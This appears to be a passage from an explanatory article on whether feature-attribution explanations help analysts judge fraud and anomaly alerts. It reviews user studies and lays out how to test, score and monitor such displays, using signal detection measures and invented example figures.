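Offline measures evaluate an explanation without asking anyone to use it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether these measures predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt. The measures included deletion and insertion tests, stability under small changes, differences between cases on either side of the decision threshold, and how much an explanation concentrated on a few features. The researchers also took into account case difficulty and participants' experience.

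None of the measures predicted greater clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident with explanations that concentrated on fewer features, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. The version with zero as its reference did best on the deletion test, but participants found it the most confusing. The version that used cases with scores in a chosen range did best on the insertion test and was also confusing. The version participants rated clearest was closer to average on these tests.

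This may be partly because the measures used every feature while participants saw only the top four. Two versions can score differently because of features that nobody saw. Ratings of clarity and confidence are also opinions, so this comparison doesn't show whether offline measures predict correct decisions.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the correctness of an explanation affected what people could do. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The AI looked for a peak or a valley in one short stretch of each curve, but random bumps elsewhere looked much the same. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that supposedly mattered. People were split into four groups, for which the highlight covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch, with the rest shifted to one side.

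Participants first practised on 20 curves, with feedback on the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who named the AI's rule | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | – |
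| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

People's accuracy clearly fell when the highlight was only 70% correct. Reducing correctness further had little effect, since people were already close to guessing. The difference between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of about 15 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of about 2. Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold, but four levels of correctness are too few to locate it.

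Even a perfect highlight helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw it, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others stayed near 50%. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. The others may have learned to use the pattern without being able to describe it. Across all four groups, 23 of the 200 participants described only the coloured areas, as if the heatmap were the answer rather than a guide to the curve.

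Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor indicator of how accurate their predictions were. More than a third of participants in the two lowest groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were close to chance. Ratings and accuracy were related only when the highlight was fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

The two studies are compatible. A badly misplaced explanation can stop people from learning what a model does, so offline tests are useful for rejecting faulty methods, but small differences between methods that pass those tests may have no visible effect on users. The simulated AI in Baer and colleagues' experiment was always right, so they didn't test whether a correct explanation helps people reject a wrong alert. They also gave every group some explanation, so they couldn't test whether a poor one is worse than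 none.

### Why the results are mixed

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared its explanations with:

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weerts and colleagues, first experiment | 102 students | Score alone | +2 points, not significant |
| Jesus and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | Score alone | Significant gain |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | The same 3 analysts | Score alone | −1.3 to +1 point, not significant |
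| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | 37 people, 5 of them fraud analysts | Score alone | No significant change |
| Cau and Spano | 288 people online | Mainly no AI | Gain for counterfactuals only in a follow-up analysis |
| Rajhans | 12 analysts and 12 students | Other explanations | From 65% to 82% |

Most experiments that compared explanations plus the score with the score alone found no benefit from the explanations, and the one exception used a sample in which half the cases were fraud. A benefit is easier to show when the comparison is with no AI at all, because the recommendation itself may provide it. Amarasinghe and colleagues raise this objection to a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists assessed the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with a model's predictions and SHAP values than on their own, but the study did not test the predictions without SHAP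 values.

How much an explanation helps also depends on the task. In the study by Baer and colleagues, people couldn't find the relevant part of a curve without help, so an accurate highlight gave them new information. A fraud analyst can already see the addresses, the purchases and the card's history. She also has to decide whether the customer is a thief, and knowing why the classifier gave a payment a high score doesn't tell her that.

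An attribution is most likely to help if it leads an analyst to check something she would otherwise have missed. The first experiment by Weerts and colleagues used only five census facts, so participants had little chance of missing one. The fraud data used by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 54 features, so there was more to overlook, but participants could only read the values and see how they compared with others. They couldn't call the customer or open a transfer log. The analysts interviewed by Amarasinghe and colleagues wanted explanations to show how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also wanted the screen rearranged so that the relevant records were easier to find.

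Lack of expertise is a less convincing reason for the null results, because neither students nor the professional fraud analysts in the more realistic study gained anything from SHAP. After accounting for other differences, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that professional analysts were no more accurate than other participants, though five professionals are too few to settle the question. Experts may gain nothing because they already know which features to check, and novices because they don't know what to do with that information.

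None of these studies varied how much time people had, so they can't show whether explanations help more under time pressure. SHAP slowed the fraud analysts down, though an attribution might save time by narrowing the search. At 16 extra seconds each, 109 alerts would take another 29 minutes a day. That might be worthwhile if the explanations prevented mistakes, but there was no sign that they did.

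Most of the studies are too small to detect modest effects, especially on the rare cases that matter most. For example, if analysts catch half of the frauds without explanations, a study would need about 390 frauds in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. Amarasinghe and colleagues had about 75. Adding more genuine payments would help little, because the share of frauds caught is calculated only from the frauds.

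## Testing whether analysts accept and reject alerts correctly

The published experiments didn't use alerts from unsupervised anomaly detectors, so an organisation with such a detector can't learn from them whether attributions will help its analysts. It can find out by running its own test on closed cases, where a wrong decision does no harm.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, advise starting with a pilot without explanations. They prove that an explanation computed only from the record and the model's output adds nothing for a perfectly rational reader who has both and knows how every possible record relates to the truth. Real analysts don't have that knowledge, so an attribution can still help them use information they would otherwise overlook. But if analysts in the pilot already catch nearly everything that can be learned from the record, attributions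 can add little, and information from outside the record, such as a list of planned backups, might help more.

### Choosing the alerts

Each test alert needs a settled outcome, such as the finding of a completed investigation or a confirmed logging fault. An earlier analyst's quick verdict isn't enough, because it may be the kind of mistake the test is meant to detect. Alerts that analysts dismissed within a minute rarely have a settled outcome, so the organisation should investigate a random sample of them. Without this sample, the test would leave out the false alerts that are easiest to reject and the real ones that analysts wrongly dismissed.

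The test also needs plenty of false alerts, but matching the proportions of the live queue would make it very large. If 9 of 109 alerts in the live queue are real, a test with 60 real alerts would need about 670 false ones. A smaller test could use 60 real and 140 false alerts and adjust the results to the live proportions. However, analysts may notice the higher share of real alerts and accept alerts more readily than they would at work.

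The false alerts in the test should have the same mix of causes as those in the live queue. If logging faults caused most of them, the test would favour any display that sends analysts to the logs.

### Four versions of the display

The test compares four displays: the record alone, the record with its anomaly score, and the record and score with either a real attribution or an uninformative (placebo) one.

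| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Record with score, against record alone | Effect of the score |
| Real attribution, against record with score | Total effect of adding the attribution |
| Placebo, against record with score | Effect of showing something that looks like an explanation |
| Real attribution, against placebo | Effect of the attribution's content |

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used a placebo control for feature attributions. This control matters because meaningless explanations can change what people do. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites an earlier study in which meaningless explanations strongly increased agreement with a classifier, compared with no explanation.

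One way to make a placebo is to borrow an explanation from another case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) did this with written explanations in a task where people judged the size of a model's error. They were right 48% of the time with the real explanation, 46% with a borrowed one and 45% with none. Real explanations significantly raised people's confidence, while the effect of borrowed ones narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two, so the rise may have had little to do with the explanations' content.

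Testers should edit an attribution borrowed from another alert so that the display still shows the current alert's values and the contributions add up to the current score. Otherwise the analyst would notice the mismatch. The fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study could evidently tell that the placebo explanations were poor, so testers should ask analysts afterwards whether any explanations seemed wrong.

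A placebo can also distract people, so a real attribution that beats it may still be no better than the score alone. In other cases a placebo can improve accuracy, as in an experiment that Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed, where people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but random heatmaps raised it by 7. Without the random heatmaps, a tester would have credited all 10 points to which words were highlighted.

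The versions should differ only in the explanation. In the puzzle experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, so people without explanations could work faster and with fewer interruptions. An attribution that loads two seconds after the rest of the alert would cause a similar problem.

### Assigning alerts to analysts

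Suppose four analysts each judge all 200 alerts once. The tester randomly divides the alerts into four sets, each with 15 real and 35 false alerts, and rotates the versions:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | Record | Score | Attribution | Placebo |
| Analyst 2 | Score | Attribution | Placebo | Record |
| Analyst 3 | Attribution | Placebo | Record | Score |
| Analyst 4 | Placebo | Record | Score | Attribution |

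Every alert appears once in each version, so a difficult alert doesn't put any one version at a disadvantage. If everyone works through the sets from left to right, each version also appears once in each position. The fraud study used a fixed order, and Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the end.

Even with rotation, seeing one version can affect how an analyst responds to the next. For example, an analyst who recognises a placebo may distrust the real attributions she sees later. An organisation with enough staff can avoid this by giving the two versions to different people.

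The software should record the version, the decision, the time taken and the analyst's confidence. The confidence question has to be the same in every version so that the answers can be compared. If analysts can pass an alert to a senior colleague at work, they should be able to do so in the test. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior colleague would decide correctly and added 600 seconds to the decision time.

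Analysts in the test should also have about as much time per alert as they normally do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists too little time among the reasons people miss signs of a problem.

Baer and colleagues registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data. An organisation can do the same internally by writing down its main measure and the improvement that would justify a launch. This makes it harder to pick afterwards whichever of ten measures happened to improve.

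### Separating judgment from willingness to accept

An attribution can make analysts better at telling real alerts from false ones, or simply more willing to accept alerts. Signal detection theory separates the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive advice from an AI. In an alert test, the hit rate $H$ is the share of real alerts that analysts accept, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of false alerts that they accept. Then

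$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The first measure, $d'$ (d-prime), shows how well analysts tell the two kinds of alert apart, and 0 means not at all. The second, $c$, shows how reluctant they are to accept, and a negative value means that they lean towards accepting.

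Here are invented results for two of the four versions, with 200 decisions each:

| | Record and score | With attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts accepted | 48 of 60 (80%) | 53 of 60 (88%) |
| False alerts accepted | 42 of 140 (30%) | 59 of 140 (42%) |
| Accuracy | 73% | 67% |
| $d'$ | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| $c$ | −0.16 | −0.50 |

With attributions, analysts caught five more real alerts but accepted 17 more false ones. Their $d'$ barely changed, so they became more willing to accept alerts but no better at distinguishing real ones from false ones. Telling them to accept more alerts when in doubt would probably have had much the same effect.

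The fall in accuracy mostly reflects the large share of false alerts in the test.

Two hundred decisions per version are too few to tell whether $d'$ changed, though. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.6 to +0.65. An increase of 0.65 would let analysts accept 93% of real alerts instead of 80% without accepting more false ones. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.2 would take roughly 2,000 decisions per version, and more if some analysts are much better than others. A small team may be able to detect only large effects.

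### What mistakes cost

Whether the change in the example is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a real alert than to investigate a false one. If a miss costs as much as $r$ needless investigations, the total cost is

$$\text{cost}=r\times\text{missed real alerts}+\text{accepted false alerts}.$$

| | Record and score | With attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, a miss costs 10 investigations | 162 | 129 |
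| Test set, a miss costs 2 investigations | 66 | 73 |
| Live queue of 109 alerts, a miss costs 10 investigations | 48 | 53 |

On the test set, attributions help if a miss is more than 3.4 times as bad as a needless investigation. The last row applies the same acceptance rates to a day with 9 real and 100 false alerts. Attributions now do more harm than good even if a miss is ten times as bad, because there are far more false alerts to accept for each real one. They would help only if a miss were more than about 16 times as bad. An organisation that didn't adjust for the live proportions of real and false alerts could therefore adopt attributions and end up worse off.

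Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also measure decisions by their payoff. One of their comparisons is with a simple policy, such as always following the AI. Accepting all 200 test alerts would give a total loss of 140. If a miss counts as much as ten investigations, the analysts who saw only the score did worse than if they had accepted every alert.

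They also separate the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. They applied this to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this caused little of the loss. Most came from following it on the wrong questions, which warning people to be more sceptical would have done little to fix.

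Berger and colleagues had a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decided when the two disagreed. In all ten of their data sets, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. The gain came largely from confirming the AI's correct answers, and the AI was right in 77% of cases. In an alert queue, a second analyst would review every alert the first one dismissed. When only 8% of alerts are real, most of those dismissals would be correct, so the method may not work as well.

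### Changed minds and confidence

Many researchers ask people for a decision both before and after they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and 20 of them used this two-step design. The design allows two further measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of initial mistakes that a person corrects after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially correct decisions that a person keeps after receiving wrong advice.

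Suppose that with the record alone, the analysts in the example would have accepted 40 real and 40 false alerts, and that they never withdraw an acceptance. They would then have wrongly dismissed 20 real alerts and correctly dismissed 100 false ones. With the score, they accept 8 of those 20 real alerts and still reject 98 of the 100 false ones. With the attribution, they accept 13 of the 20 and still reject 81 of the 100. Relative AI reliance therefore rises from 40% to 65%, and relative self-reliance falls from 98% to 81%.

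Neither measure includes the 40 false alerts that the analysts accepted at first. If an attribution led an analyst to notice the duplicate transfer in alert A and reject the alert, these measures would miss that benefit, even though the display is meant to provide it. People may also stick to their first answer. A one-step test is closer to normal work and should provide the main result, with a two-step test on separate alerts as a supplement.

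The tester can compare analysts' confidence with their accuracy by asking them how likely each alert is to be real. About 80% of the alerts that analysts rate at about 80% should turn out to be real. Analysts need to know what share of the test alerts are real, because someone used to a share of 8% would otherwise give estimates that are too low. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, so lower is better. An analyst who gives a false alert a 90% chance of being real scores 0.81 on that alert, while one who gives it a 60% chance scores 0.36.

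In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, people rated placebo explanations about as highly as useful ones, which is another reason not to rely on satisfaction ratings.

### Monitoring after launch

After launch, the organisation investigates the alerts that analysts accept and usually learns nothing more about those they dismiss. The share of accepted alerts that turn out to be real therefore doesn't measure how many real alerts analysts missed. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe the same problem with biopsies, where a doctor who decides against one doesn't find out whether the patient had the disease.

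A random audit of dismissed alerts can fill this gap, but it takes a long time. At the rates in the example, analysts with attributions would dismiss about 59 alerts a day, about one of them real. Over 100 days, they would dismiss 5,900 alerts and miss about 105 anomalies. Investigating a random 5% of the dismissed alerts, or about three a day, would find about five of those anomalies. The organisation would then estimate about 100 misses, but the true number could plausibly be from 30 to 230. Auditing more of the dismissed alerts with high scores would find more of the misses, but the estimate would then have to correct for the uneven sampling. The organisation can also stage incidents, so that it knows the right answer in advance, and test whether analysts catch them.

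Training the next version of the detector on analysts' decisions can also make it less accurate. In the example, 59 of the 112 alerts accepted with attributions were false. If engineers labeled every accepted alert a real anomaly, more than half of those labels would be wrong. Retraining could also reinforce the errors. If attributions that rank the page count first lead analysts to accept harmless printing alerts, a detector trained on those decisions would give page counts more weight and raise more such alerts, with the page count even more prominent in the explanation.

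Engineers should train the model on the outcomes of investigations and leave unaudited dismissals unlabelled. They should also keep some audited alerts out of training to test each new version. If they store each decision with the display the analyst saw, they can find labels that a faulty explanation may have influenced.

A change in the data can look like a change in the analysts' judgement. At the example's acceptance rates, about 16% of accepted alerts in the live queue are real. If real anomalies became half as common, that share would drop to about 9% even if the analysts judged equally well. The audits can show whether the hit rate and false-alarm rate have also changed. A new backup system can make 900 MB a normal daily download, and the detector and the normal ranges on the display would then be out of date. After such a change or a retraining, the organisation should repeat a small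 version of the test with recent cases.

Analysts also change as they get used to a display. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, people got faster as they reviewed more cases, with no clear change in accuracy. The researchers note that their experiment couldn't capture longer-term learning. Raees and Papangelis found that few studies track how reliance develops over time. An analyst might learn which attributions to distrust, or she might stop opening the logs because the top feature is usually plausible. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest training people with each display, giving them feedback on their performance, and measuring only the decisions they make afterwards.

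To track these effects in live work, the organisation can leave the attribution off a random 10% of alerts. In 100 days, that would produce about 1,090 alerts for comparison, around 90 of them real. The organisation needs to audit both groups at the same rate, or the group audited more often will appear to have more misses. Placebos should stay out of the live queue, because a misleading one could cause an analyst to dismiss a real attack.
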